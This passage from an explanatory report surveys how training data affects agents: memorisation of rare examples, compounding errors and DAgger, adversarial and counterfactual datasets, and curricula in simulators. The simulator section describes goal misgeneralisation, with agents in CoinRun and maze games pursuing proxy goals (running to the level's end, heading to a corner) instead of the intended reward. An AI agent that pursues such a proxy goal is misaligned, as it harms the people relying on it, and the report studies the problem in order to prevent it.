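- The model's answer on one example carries over to others in its subpopulation. Feldman proves this for certain linear classifiers and thinks it likely for deep networks.
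- Errors in the labels are uncommon enough that the label of a single example is more likely to be right than any alternative.

This theoretical setting fits language-model agents poorly. One message may be both a complaint about broken goods and a refund request, and many replies may be acceptable. Agents are also built on models already trained on a great deal of text, so an example that is unique in the fine-tuning data may not be new to the model. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) calls it unclear how far such settings carry over to more typical datasets, even for classifiers.

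### Tests of the long-tail theory

Measuring memorisation directly would mean retraining a model without each example in turn. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, avoided this by training thousands of models on random 70% subsets of the data and comparing the models trained with and without each example. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, about 32% of the training images had memorisation scores of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing a random set of the same size lowered it by about 2.6.

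So the memorised images were worth more than ordinary ones, but only by about 0.8 points. Most of the loss came from having less data. The memorised set also contained mislabelled images and outliers, which probably reduced its value.

In 1,641 pairs of images, memorising the training image substantially raised accuracy on the test image. The two images in most pairs were visibly similar. The theory predicts this effect, but the pairs involved only 1,462 test images, or 2.92% of the test set. Of those, 1,298 depended on a single training image.

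Training that limits memorisation should reduce accuracy most on rare examples. Differentially private training limits it to protect people's data, by capping how much each example can change the model and then adding random noise. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves for a simple two-layer network that models trained this way make considerably more errors on atypical examples than on the data as a whole. The paper's experiments on two standard image datasets agreed.

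Memorised examples may also help with situations that differ from all of them. In *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) trained networks to add three digits, each shown as a separate image. They included ten characters from other writing systems, assigned each a number from 0 to 9, and showed each in only one training example. Each test example contained two of these characters, which never appeared together in training.

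Three networks that processed each image separately before combining the results did well, with average test losses of 0.14 to 0.18 (lower is better). A strong penalty on large parameters, which prevented memorisation, raised their test losses to between 0.64 and 2.87, though their training losses stayed at about 0.05 or less. A network that mixed the three images together from the start had a test loss of about 23 with or without the penalty.

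If agents worked like the three successful networks, a developer could train on database timeouts and vague customers separately, without examples that combine them. That is still a guess, because Zhou and colleagues proved their result for linear models and tested it on small image networks. They also reused the exact images of the rare characters from training, so the test shows that a network can recombine what it has memorised, but not that it can recognise a new example of something it has seen once. They warn that memorisation can do harm when a rare feature is mislabelled or happens to occur alongside an unrelated one.

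### How small errors compound

In these results, one mistake has no effect on the next example, but an agent's mistakes affect the situations it faces later. If the shop's agent opens the wrong order, every later step starts from that mistake, and recordings of careful clerks may contain nothing similar.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out how costly this can be. Let ε be the chance that the learner departs from the expert at a given step, measured in the situations that the expert encounters, and let *T* be the number of steps, also called the horizon. If each step costs at most 1, then

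cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + *T*²ε.

One factor of *T* comes from the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other from the number of later steps it can spoil.

If the agent errs on 1% of steps in familiar situations and gets every step wrong after its first error, it makes about two errors on average over 20 steps and about seven over 40. If errors didn't affect later steps, the averages would be 0.2 and 0.4. On some problems the average number of errors does grow with the square of the number of steps, so no one can improve the bound without further assumptions. The bound still describes a worst case, because many real mistakes leave the agent in a situation it can handle.

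### DAgger

To avoid the squared cost, Ross and colleagues train the learner on the situations it gets itself into. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), works as follows:

1. The expert performs the task, and the developer trains a first learner on the recordings.
2. The learner attempts the task. The expert may take over at some steps, usually less often in each round.
3. For every situation that comes up, the expert gives the action it would have taken.
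4. The developer adds these answers to the dataset, trains a new learner on everything collected so far, and returns to step 2.

After the last round of DAgger, the developer keeps the learner that does best on a validation test. When the agent in the shop opens the wrong order, the expert's answer is to go back and search again. That answer is recovery data, which robot developers also collect. With DAgger, the developer gets recovery data for the mistakes the learner actually makes, so nobody has to predict those mistakes.

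The cost now depends on how much damage one mistake can do. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the learner disagrees with the expert at a rate ε in the situations it reaches itself, then

cost of learner ≤ cost of expert + *uT*ε.

When the expert can always recover within a few steps, *u* is a small constant and the cost grows only in proportion to the horizon. In the worst case *u* is as large as *T*, and the cost again grows with the square of the horizon. For the shop's agent, opening the wrong order has a small *u* because a second search corrects it. Sending money to the wrong person may have a very large *u*, and an expert who takes over after the payment can teach the agent little.

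Unlike the ε in the *T*²ε bound, the ε in this formula covers the learner's own, messier situations, where imitating the expert may be harder, so switching to DAgger does not simply replace one factor of *T* with *u*. DAgger's guarantee also requires an expert who can answer in any situation the learner reaches, enough rounds of training, and a strongly convex loss function (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). Neural networks do not have such a loss, so for them DAgger is well motivated but has no strict guarantee.

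DAgger also corrects only for situations that the learner brings about in its training environment. If the training database never times out, whatever the learner does, the expert never shows how to handle a timeout. A developer who wants timeouts in the data therefore has to add them.

### A revised view of the horizon

For years, researchers took the squared cost as a reason to expect plain imitation to fail on long tasks. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that this was partly a result of how earlier work had analysed the problem. They studied imitation with the logarithmic loss, which penalises the learner for giving a low probability to the expert's action and is the usual loss for language models. With *n* recorded episodes, the learner's shortfall is at most on the order of

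*R* · log|Π| / *n*,

where *R* is the largest total reward in an episode and |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent. If each step earns up to one point, *R* equals the horizon and the shortfall grows linearly.

This is because the recordings limit the chance that the learner departs from the expert at least once in an episode. Even if any departure ruins the whole episode, the loss is that chance multiplied by the episode length, *T*. This is compatible with the *T*²ε bound because that bound assumes a given error rate per step, while Foster and colleagues assume a given number of recordings. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall did not grow as the episodes got longer.

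The linear result requires an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner that uses the same parameters at every step and can represent the expert exactly. Under these conditions, interactive methods such as DAgger provably cannot improve on plain imitation in general, although they can on particular problems.

Language-model agents use the same parameters at every step, but they often don't meet the other two conditions. A language model acting as the expert usually picks its words partly at random. Foster and colleagues show that for experts that act randomly, the squared cost is unavoidable in the worst case unless a condition similar to a small *u* holds.

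The learner is also often a small model copying a much larger one, which it may be unable to match. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) shows that in this case, standard training to predict the next word can amplify errors as the text gets longer. The data contain enough information to avoid the amplification, but computationally efficient algorithms can only reduce it up to a limit.

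### Expert corrections for language-model agents

For a language-model agent, the current situation includes the whole transcript so far. Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* that an agent can therefore drift from its training data through its own earlier words as well as through changes in its surroundings. This makes full recovery harder than in the classical theory. Even after the shop's agent finds the right order, its transcript still contains the wrong one, unlike any clean recording.

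They also found the original DAgger awkward for such agents. It asks the expert for one action at a time and then lets the learner continue, so it is unclear how to check whether the expert's action would have solved the task. In their version, the learner starts a software repair, and the expert takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns and finishes it. They keep the attempt only if the repaired program passes its tests, and they train the learner only on the expert's part. This version does not have DAgger's theoretical guarantee.

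On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, this method improved on imitating complete expert recordings by a relative 14% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 13% for a 32-billion-parameter model. Some attempts that passed the tests were still poor training data because they contained long loops in which the learner read the same files again and again. Training on these attempts could severely damage performance, so the researchers filtered them out.

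Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, stay closer to the original. At each turn, either the learner or a stronger teacher is picked at random to act, and the teacher is picked less often as training goes on. The teacher also supplies the action it would take at every turn. On SWE-bench Verified, learners with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than the best alternative method.

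That alternative, on-policy distillation, also trains the learner on situations it reaches itself, so the gain over it must come from something else, such as the teacher helping early attempts reach a useful end. On 100 tasks held out from the training collection, the gains were only one and three tasks. Li and colleagues also tried having the teacher take over partway through a task and finish it, much as Lauffer and colleagues do. This beat plain imitation and reinforcement learning but only matched on-policy distillation.

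Both teams trained and tested on ordinary software repairs, so their results concern recovery from an agent's own mistakes. They do not show whether the same training helps when a tool returns a wrong result or a user leaves out something essential.

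## Adding difficult examples to language and image datasets

Researchers have tested curated data longest on systems that give a single answer to each input, such as question-answering models and image classifiers. Mistakes don't compound in these systems, so the training data's effect is easier to isolate. Most controlled language experiments date from 2019 to 2021 and used models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than the models behind current agents.

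### Questions written to fool a model

In adversarial data collection, people write examples while watching a model's answers and try to make it fail. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, compared this with ordinary question writing in a randomised trial. They split paid workers into three groups, which all wrote questions about the same Wikipedia passages. Two groups worked against a live model (BERT or ELECTRA) and earned a 15-cent bonus for each question it got wrong. The third group saw no model. The trial took seven months, cost about $50,000 and produced over 150,000 questions.

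The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. The first contained the questions that had fooled BERT. For each passage, they drew the same number of questions at random from everything the adversarial writers had written about it to make the second set, and the same number from the ordinary writers' questions to make the third.

Training on adversarial questions improved results on tests that other researchers had built to fool models. On the hardest of these tests, RoBERTa answered 12.8% of questions exactly right after training on ordinary questions and 21.9% after training on questions that had fooled BERT. But on nine of 12 datasets from other sources, BERT did significantly better after training on ordinary questions, and on six of those nine the difference was more than ten percentage points.

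One reason is that the writers soon learned what BERT was good at and avoided it. In held-out sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. Questions beginning with "who" fell from 220 to 159. Adversarial writing therefore made the questions harder but also changed how often each type appeared, and most of the other datasets did not share the new mix. An exception was DROP, which is heavy on numerical reasoning and was itself built adversarially, and RoBERTa's score on it rose from 24.4% to 34.1%.

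BERT did worse when trained only on the questions that had fooled BERT than when trained on the random sample from the same adversarial writers. Averaged over the 12 datasets, it scored 9.8 points lower with the fooling questions than with ordinary ones, but only 3.0 points lower with the random sample. Training on the random sample also led to slightly higher scores on the adversarial tests. Wrongly labelled questions may partly explain this, because a model that answers such a question correctly counts as fooled, and a separate group of workers checked only about a fifth of the questions.

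Mixing in 23,100 existing ordinary questions reduced the two deficits to 6.1 and 1.8 points. Adding adversarial examples to a large ordinary dataset is therefore less risky than training on them alone, but in this trial, adding the same number of ordinary questions instead still gave better results on most other datasets.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that a single round of collection was not enough. They studied natural language inference, in which a model decides whether a sentence follows from a passage. They chose ten passages and had workers write 550 sentences in each of 20 rounds. Some workers saw no model, some saw a fixed model, and some saw a model retrained after every round. Workers could keep using the same tricks against the fixed model, but they fooled the retrained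 model less often as it was updated, so they had to find new ones.

For the test, experts wrote almost 1,000 sentences about the same ten passages without using a model. For the first four rounds, ordinary data gave the best results. After 20 rounds, the data written against the retrained model gave the highest accuracy, 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than ordinary data. People scored 93.2%. The adversarial sentences used more varied language and contained fewer clues that gave away the answer. A classifier given only the sentences, without the passages, judged 75.4% of the ordinary examples correctly, compared with 69.7% of the adversarial ones.

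Each adversarial example cost about twice as much to collect as an ordinary one, and part of the benefit was specific to the model the writers had tried to fool. When Wallace and colleagues trained a different model, ALBERT, on the same data, its accuracy was 83.1% with the ordinary sentences and 85.8% with the adversarial ones, a reduction in errors of about 16%.

The two studies seem to disagree because they tested different things. The randomised trial spread its 11,300 questions over about 3,400 passages, or roughly three each. Wallace and colleagues had about 700 usable sentences per passage, enough to cover much of what anyone might ask about it, and they tested on those same passages. On two datasets about other texts, all three kinds of training left the model's accuracy about the same as before the new data. Neither team found a general gain on material from elsewhere.

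Wallace and colleagues found none of the losses seen in the randomised trial, probably because their model had already trained on three large ordinary datasets. Mixing in ordinary questions similarly reduced the losses in the trial. Their results favour many rounds of adversarial collection when the task is narrow and the cases the model handles in use come from the same small domain, such as a single shop's refund rules.

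### Edits that flip the answer

Editors can also change an ordinary example just enough to change the correct answer. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) had workers reverse the sentiment of film reviews without making unnecessary changes. A horror film stays a horror film in both versions, so a model that has learned to associate horror with bad reviews gets one of the two wrong. Each pair is therefore a distinguishing case. In the shop, a comparable pair would be two refund requests that differ only in whether the customer is entitled to the money.

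A small neural network trained on 1,707 original reviews classified 79.3% of original test reviews correctly but only 55.7% of edited ones. After training on both original and edited reviews, it scored 81.7% on the original test reviews and 92.0% on the edited ones. However, the second training set was twice as large, and the edited test reviews came from the same editing process as the edited training reviews.

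Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, added the missing control, an equal amount of ordinary data. Using the inference examples from the same project, they trained RoBERTa on 1,700 originals, on those originals plus their edited versions (8,300 examples in all), or on 8,300 ordinary examples. They tested each model on a dataset with more varied sources. The model trained with edits did better than the one trained on the originals alone, but no better than the one trained on 8,300 ordinary examples. On test sentences with an added negation, it did worse than both. Because an edited sentence repeats most of the original, the edited set contained only about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set of the same size.

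Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain why such edits can do harm. Take a passage about a woman whose two children are eating pizza, and the sentence "The two children near the lady are eating something", which follows from it. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking", and the sentence now contradicts the passage. The word "two" appears in both versions. Let *x* = 1 mean that the number matches the passage, and let *y* be +1 for a sentence that follows and −1 for one that doesn't. Over the pair, the average of *x* times *y* is

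(1 × 1 + 1 × (−1)) / 2 = 0.

If the edits never change the number in a sentence, a simple linear model trained on the original and edited pairs learns to ignore it, and then fails when a sentence says "three children". Editors want the model to ignore irrelevant features such as a film's genre, but the data doesn't distinguish these from useful features that nobody thought to edit. Joshi and He show that when the edits cover too little of the useful information, a linear model can have a larger error than if it had seen no edits.

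Trained language models showed a similar pattern. Joshi and He sorted the edits by type and trained RoBERTa on sets of 1,400 examples. Each set contained either all ordinary examples or half originals and half edits of one type. The table gives percentage accuracy on three types of edited test examples.

| Training data | Swapped words | Inserted words | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary examples | 75.2 | 74.9 | 69.3 |
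| Swapped words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 66.0 |
| Inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| Replaced phrases | 77.1 | 76.4 | 66.8 |

Training on inserted words raised accuracy on insertions by about four points but lowered it on negation by 14. Training on replaced phrases transferred better to other types of edit, probably because that category is broad enough to include many of them. When Joshi and He included more types of edit but kept the number of examples fixed, accuracy on a different dataset rose. Similarly, if a shop builds all its refund pairs by changing the purchase date, its agent could learn to overlook whether the item was excluded from refunds.

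Edits also helped less as other resources improved. On inference, they beat ordinary data only in training sets of fewer than about 2,000 examples. With the full set of edits, BERT scored 60.2% on the other dataset, against 59.7% with ordinary data, a difference within the variation between runs. RoBERTa, which had seen more text in its initial training, scored 70.0% with the edits and 73.8% with ordinary data. Current models have seen far more text than either, so if this trend continues, small sets of such edits will help them less.

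Looser edits may avoid some of these problems. In *NeuroCounterfactuals* (2022), a language model rewrote film reviews more freely. Training on its versions worked better than training on human edits in most tests with reviews from other sources, but worse on test reviews that people had edited. *COCO-Counterfactuals* (2023) extends the method to images. It reports that adding 20,892 automatically made image-caption examples improved the matching of images to captions, both on the familiar dataset and on others. Removing the examples that people judged to be wrongly labelled made little difference.

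### Examples a model gets right only some of the time

A developer can also select from existing data instead of writing anything new. In *Dataset Cartography*, Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020) recorded how much probability a model gave to the correct label of each example after every pass through the training data. With *E* passes and a probability p_e after pass *e*, they define

- confidence: μ = (1/*E*) Σ p_e
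- variability: σ = √[(1/*E*) Σ (p_e − μ)²]

An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9 has a confidence of 0.55 and a variability of about 0.30. Examples with high variability are called ambiguous, while those with low variability are called easy if confidence is high and hard if it is low.

They then trained new RoBERTa models on different thirds of WinoGrande, a set of sentences in which the model must choose the right noun to fill a gap. They tested these models on held-out WinoGrande sentences and on a separately written set of similar puzzles.

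| Training data | WinoGrande | Separate puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| All examples | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Random third | 73.3 | 85.6 |
| Third with highest confidence | 69.4 | 83.9 |
| Third with lowest confidence | 77.9 | 87.2 |
| Third with highest variability | 78.7 | 87.6 |

Models trained on the most ambiguous third of the data did better than models trained on a random third on both tests, and better than models trained on the full dataset on the separate puzzles. Three other datasets gave similar results. For example, on a question-answering test with misleading sentences added, models trained on the ambiguous third scored 83.9%, compared with 81.7% for the full data and 78.3% for a random third. This is good evidence for selecting difficult examples, because the random third controls for quantity and the tests came from elsewhere. However, the method requires training on all the data first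 to identify the ambiguous examples.

Difficult examples alone were sometimes not enough. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained a model on only the most ambiguous 17% of WinoGrande, or less, it did no better than guessing, although random subsets of similar size still worked unless they were very small. Replacing a tenth of the ambiguous 17% with easy examples raised the model's accuracy on WinoGrande above that of the random subset, but replacing too many lowered it again.

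The examples with consistently low confidence also included many errors. The researchers trained a simple detector to flag likely mistakes from confidence alone, then relabelled a sample by hand. In WinoGrande, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or had no clear answer, compared with 13% of the others. In an inference dataset, the figures were 76% and 4%. This supports the suspicion about the questions that BERT got wrong, and a developer who collects an agent's failures should therefore check the labels before training on them.

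### Gains that accuracy alone would predict

A higher score on unfamiliar data can simply mean that a model has become better at everything. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* therefore introduces effective robustness, the accuracy on shifted data beyond what accuracy on the standard test predicts. The prediction, β, comes from a line fitted to 78 classifiers that had no special robustness training:

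ρ = (accuracy on shifted data) − β(accuracy on the standard test).

Suppose one classifier scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted images, and another scores 90% and 76%. The second is one point better on shifted images, but its accuracy drops 14 points from the standard test, compared with five for the first. If the line predicts 65% for the first classifier and 76% for the second on shifted images, the first has ten points of effective robustness and the second has none. Replacing an ordinary 80% classifier, which scores 65% on shifted images, with the 90% one would raise accuracy on those images by 11 points without improving effective robustness.

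Effective robustness can also be misleading on its own, because it can rise while accuracy falls on both the standard and shifted tests. Classifiers trained to resist tiny, deliberately harmful changes to images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on a test with neighbouring video frames. Yet for one common architecture, this training lowered accuracy on the worst frames by 8.5 points. The paper therefore also measures relative robustness, which is how much the training changes a model's accuracy on the shifted test. A useful method should improve both effective and relative robustness.

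Training on the ambiguous third of WinoGrande does well by this standard. Compared with training on the full dataset, it lowered accuracy on WinoGrande by one point but raised accuracy on the separate puzzles by 1.6 points, so better general accuracy can't explain the gain.

Tests built from one model's failures can also be misleading. ImageNet-A consists of images that the classifier ResNet-50 got wrong. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to chance on it, and scores rise steeply among more accurate models. A modest general improvement can therefore look like a large gain in robustness. The same could happen if a developer tested a new agent only on cases its predecessor had failed.

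### Curated scans and synthetic images in 2026

More recent work on images often tries to select a useful subset of a large pool of data. In *Reference-Guided Data Curation for 3D Medical Vision-Language Pretraining*, Patsatzi, Kumar and colleagues (2026) selected abdominal CT scans and their reports to train a model to detect diseases. They ranked each scan and each report by its similarity to the nearest item in a vetted reference set of about 5,000, combined the two rankings and kept the top 4,500. This method favours scans that resemble good examples and does not deliberately look for rare ones, but the selected set contained a larger share of rare findings.

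The model trained on this selection matched the F1 score of one trained on all 15,000 scans from the main institution. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed findings and false alarms. On scans from a second institution, the model scored 0.700 when the pool contained none of that institution's data and 0.710 when it contained some, compared with 0.689 for the model trained on all 15,000 scans. Models trained on random selections scored at most 0.635. Performance also depended less on how common a disease was in training, with the correlation between the two moving from 0.35 to −0.16.

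The advantage over random selection is considerable. The gains over the full 15,000 scans, 0.011 and 0.021, are small and could be chance, since the 95% interval for one of the random selections on this test was wider, running from 0.560 to 0.610. Patsatzi and colleagues also tried a more direct approach to rare diseases, rebalancing the reference set so that diseases were more evenly represented, but F1 on the main institution's scans fell by 10.4% to 14.3%.

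Image generators tend to produce typical images, which is a problem for developers who use them to create edge cases. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Generation Curation of Synthetic Images via Homogeneous-Heterogeneous Splitting*, measured this by dividing the real images of each class into two groups. Images that were the closest match to at least one other image in their class were "homogeneous", and the rest were "heterogeneous". Generated images resembled the homogeneous group more, and classifiers were less accurate on the heterogeneous group. Training on unselected synthetic images could therefore add more of the kinds of images a classifier already handles well.

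To counter this, they score each generated image on fidelity (how close it is to a real image) and diversity (how far it departs from the typical ones):

score = α × diversity + (1 − α) × fidelity.

Liu and colleagues select the best-scoring images separately for each group, so that typical ones don't crowd out the rest. They report that this beat other selection methods, including on data unlike the training images, and matched the accuracy of training on real images with up to 40% fewer synthetic ones. A shop that asks a language model for thousands of unusual customer messages may likewise get many versions of the same few complaints, and would need to select for variety before training on them.

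## How many rare situations are enough in simulated worlds

A dataset contains whatever rare cases its collectors happened to find. In a simulator, researchers can set the share of rare situations exactly and keep everything else the same, so they can measure how large that share has to be before an agent learns to handle those situations. Most of these experiments use games and mazes in which a program generates a new layout, called a level, for each attempt.

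### Random variation and its limits

The simplest way to prepare an agent for unfamiliar conditions is to vary the simulator at random, a technique called domain randomisation. Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained an object detector only on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within about 1.5 cm. They reasoned that with enough variation in the simulator, the model may treat the real world as another variant. Domain randomisation became the usual baseline for later methods.

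How many rare situations are enough depends on whether the random variants include what the agent will face. According to *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021), engineers usually first build and calibrate a simulator close to the real system, so that the randomised versions cover real-world variation.

A simulator can produce many different situations without varying the feature that matters. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns its only reward by touching a coin. The training levels varied, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

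Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them to pursue a proxy goal. An agent that got stuck or ran into an enemy would instead have failed through lack of ability. They consider goal misgeneralisation potentially more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one.

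Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and larger shares reduced it further. Langosco and colleagues didn't test any share between zero and 2%, so their experiment doesn't show how few levels would be enough.

### When a wrong goal scores well enough

Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied this question in theory and then in experiments. In their maze example, described earlier, the mouse's cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. Going to the corner is the proxy goal, and most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing levels.

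Let α be the share of distinguishing levels in training, and scale the scores so that every level is worth between 0 and 1. Now take a policy that pursues the proxy goal everywhere. In non-distinguishing levels it does as well as possible, by definition. In distinguishing levels it may score 0 where the best policy scores at most 1. So over the whole of training,

average score of proxy policy ≥ best possible average − α.

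Training rarely finds the best policy. Let ε be its tolerance for error, meaning that any policy within ε of the best possible average counts as good enough. If α ≤ ε, the proxy policy can meet this standard. If distinguishing levels make up a share β of the levels in deployment and the policy loses more than C in each, its average loss there is more than βC.

For example, suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing and the tolerance is 0.02. The mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average in training, which is within the tolerance. If 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing and the mouse loses more than 0.8 in each, it loses more than 0.72 on average in deployment.

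The theorem shows that such a policy can count as near-optimal, but whether training finds it depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn. A developer also can't look up ε in advance, because it depends on the network, the training method and the length of training. A share of distinguishing levels slightly above ε isn't necessarily safe either. If the proxy policy loses only 0.25 in each of these levels, it can still count as near-optimal when their share is four times ε.

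### From one level in 100,000 to one in ten

Abdel Sadek and colleagues then trained agents in three kinds of maze, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and also trying 0% and 100%. They tested every agent on levels from the distinguishing generator. One training method, domain randomisation, draws levels at random from a fixed mix. The last column of the table gives the approximate share of distinguishing levels at which this method led agents to pursue the true goal.

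| Maze | True goal | Proxy goal | Distinguishing levels | Share needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | 10% |
| Cheese on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | Cheese and dish apart | 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well | 10 keys and 3 chests, not 3 keys and 10 chests | 10% |

Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in the distinguishing ones. Their low scores on the intended goal in the distinguishing levels therefore came mainly from pursuing the wrong goal rather than from getting lost.

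In absolute numbers, the agents saw many distinguishing levels. Each round of training used 256 new levels for 128 steps each, so a standard run of 200 million steps covered about 1.6 million levels. When 1% of levels had the cheese placed at random, the mouse in the corner maze encountered nearly 16,000 of them and still learned to go to the corner. An online shop that added 16,000 unjustified refund requests to 1.6 million training conversations might still end up with an agent that refunds everyone who asks.

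More training can partly make up for a small share of distinguishing levels. On the dish maze, Abdel Sadek and colleagues extended random sampling to 1.5 billion steps. With a 0.1% share, the agent gradually stopped pursuing the dish sometime after the usual 200 million steps. By the end it had seen about 11,700 distinguishing levels, fairly close to the roughly 16,000 that had been enough at 1%. The extra training helped less as the share fell further.

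The dish maze also shows how much the threshold depends on the proxy. The agent saw the maze as a stack of grids, each showing one kind of object. To make the dish easier to learn, the researchers included six identical grids for it but only one for the cheese. With a single dish grid, random sampling was fairly robust even at small shares, although the levels were the same. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore no guide to other tasks. If every message from an entitled customer in the shop's training data contains the word "refund" several times, that word may be the easier thing to learn, and the developer may need more distinguishing cases to counter it.

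### Selecting levels by regret

A developer can train more often on levels where the agent does badly instead of adding more rare levels. Low scores alone are a poor guide, because impossible levels also produce them. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues selected levels for low scores in the corner maze, about 80% of the stored levels had cheese that the mouse couldn't reach, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels drawn at random. The agents trained this way did badly even on ordinary levels.

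Regret is a better measure. It is the agent's shortfall from the best achievable score:

regret = best achievable score in the level − agent's average score there.

An impossible level has a regret of zero because no agent could do better. A mouse that always goes to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there and a high regret when it can reach the cheese elsewhere. Selection then works as follows:

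1. The program draws new levels at random from the usual mix, and the agent attempts them without learning from them.
2. The program estimates the agent's regret in each level.
3. It keeps the levels with the highest regret in a store of 4,096.
4. It draws levels from the store, trains the agent on them and updates their regret estimates.
5. In some versions, it also makes small random edits to these levels, such as adding a wall or moving the mouse, and stores the edited levels that have high regret.

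The version without edits comes from *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021), and the version with edits, ACCEL, comes from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022).

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an ideal form of this training prevents goal misgeneralisation. An agent that can see the whole level could in principle act optimally in every one, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training brings worst-case regret within ε of zero, the agent's regret is at most ε in any level, and therefore in any mix of levels, however rare distinguishing levels were in the original mix. But the proof assumes that the selector finds the levels with the highest regret and that training then corrects the agent's behaviour in them.

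Selection succeeded with far rarer cases than random sampling did. Every version of selection worked in the corner maze at 1%, and some worked at lower shares. The strongest version, which combined edits with an exact calculation of the best achievable score, worked in all three mazes at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. At that share, about 16 of the 1.6 million levels drawn at random in the corner maze came from the distinguishing generator. The edits in this version never turned an ordinary level into a distinguishing one, but they could make many variants of the few that were drawn.

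All methods had the same amount of training, but selection took about twice as much computing time because it needed extra attempts to estimate regret. The longer runs on the dish maze suggest that the extra computing doesn't explain selection's advantage. At the lowest shares, random sampling with 1.5 billion steps still did worse than most forms of selection with 200 million.

### When the estimates are wrong

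The exact calculation was possible because the mazes are small. For keys and chests, the program checked 21,600 possible orders of collection in each level. In most realistic tasks, nobody knows the best achievable score, so the developer has to estimate it. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried a more practical estimate, using the highest score the agent has achieved in the level.

With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling on keys and chests. Suppose the agent could open three chests in a distinguishing level but has never opened more than one, and opens one on average. Its real regret is 2, but its estimated regret is 1 − 1 = 0, so the program discards the level. In an ordinary level, the agent may open two chests on average and have once opened three. Its estimated regret is then 3 − 2 = 1, so the program keeps that level instead. ACCEL also makes edited copies of the levels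 it keeps, which seems to have made the problem worse than in the version without edits.

This weakness is not limited to keys and chests. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested two common estimates of regret on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. The estimates were poor at identifying the levels that the agent could solve only some of the time, and often gave priority to levels it had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suggest measuring learnability instead. If the agent solves a level with probability *p*,

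learnability = *p*(1 − *p*).

Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time, and zero when it always succeeds or always fails. The researchers drew thousands of random levels, stored those with the highest learnability, and trained agents on a mixture of these and new random levels. These agents did better than those trained with random sampling or regret-based selection in four settings. In two of the settings, the researchers gave their method and ACCEL the same computing time. They also tested each agent on the solvable levels where it did worst, out of 10,000 drawn at random, which is a stricter test of rare failures than an average score.

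The idea resembles the earlier finding that language models learn most from examples they get right only some of the time. But selecting levels by learnability may be a bad choice for goal misgeneralisation. A mouse that always goes to the corner almost never reaches cheese that lies elsewhere, so *p* and learnability are both near zero on the levels it needs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied this kind of selection for goal misgeneralisation.

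Researchers have not settled on a replacement for the two estimates of regret that Rutherford and colleagues found unreliable. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) selects levels by learnability. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, propose a new estimate of regret and report that it identifies challenging levels better than existing ones. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (August 2026) still uses one of the two older estimates.

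### Conditions the agent can't see

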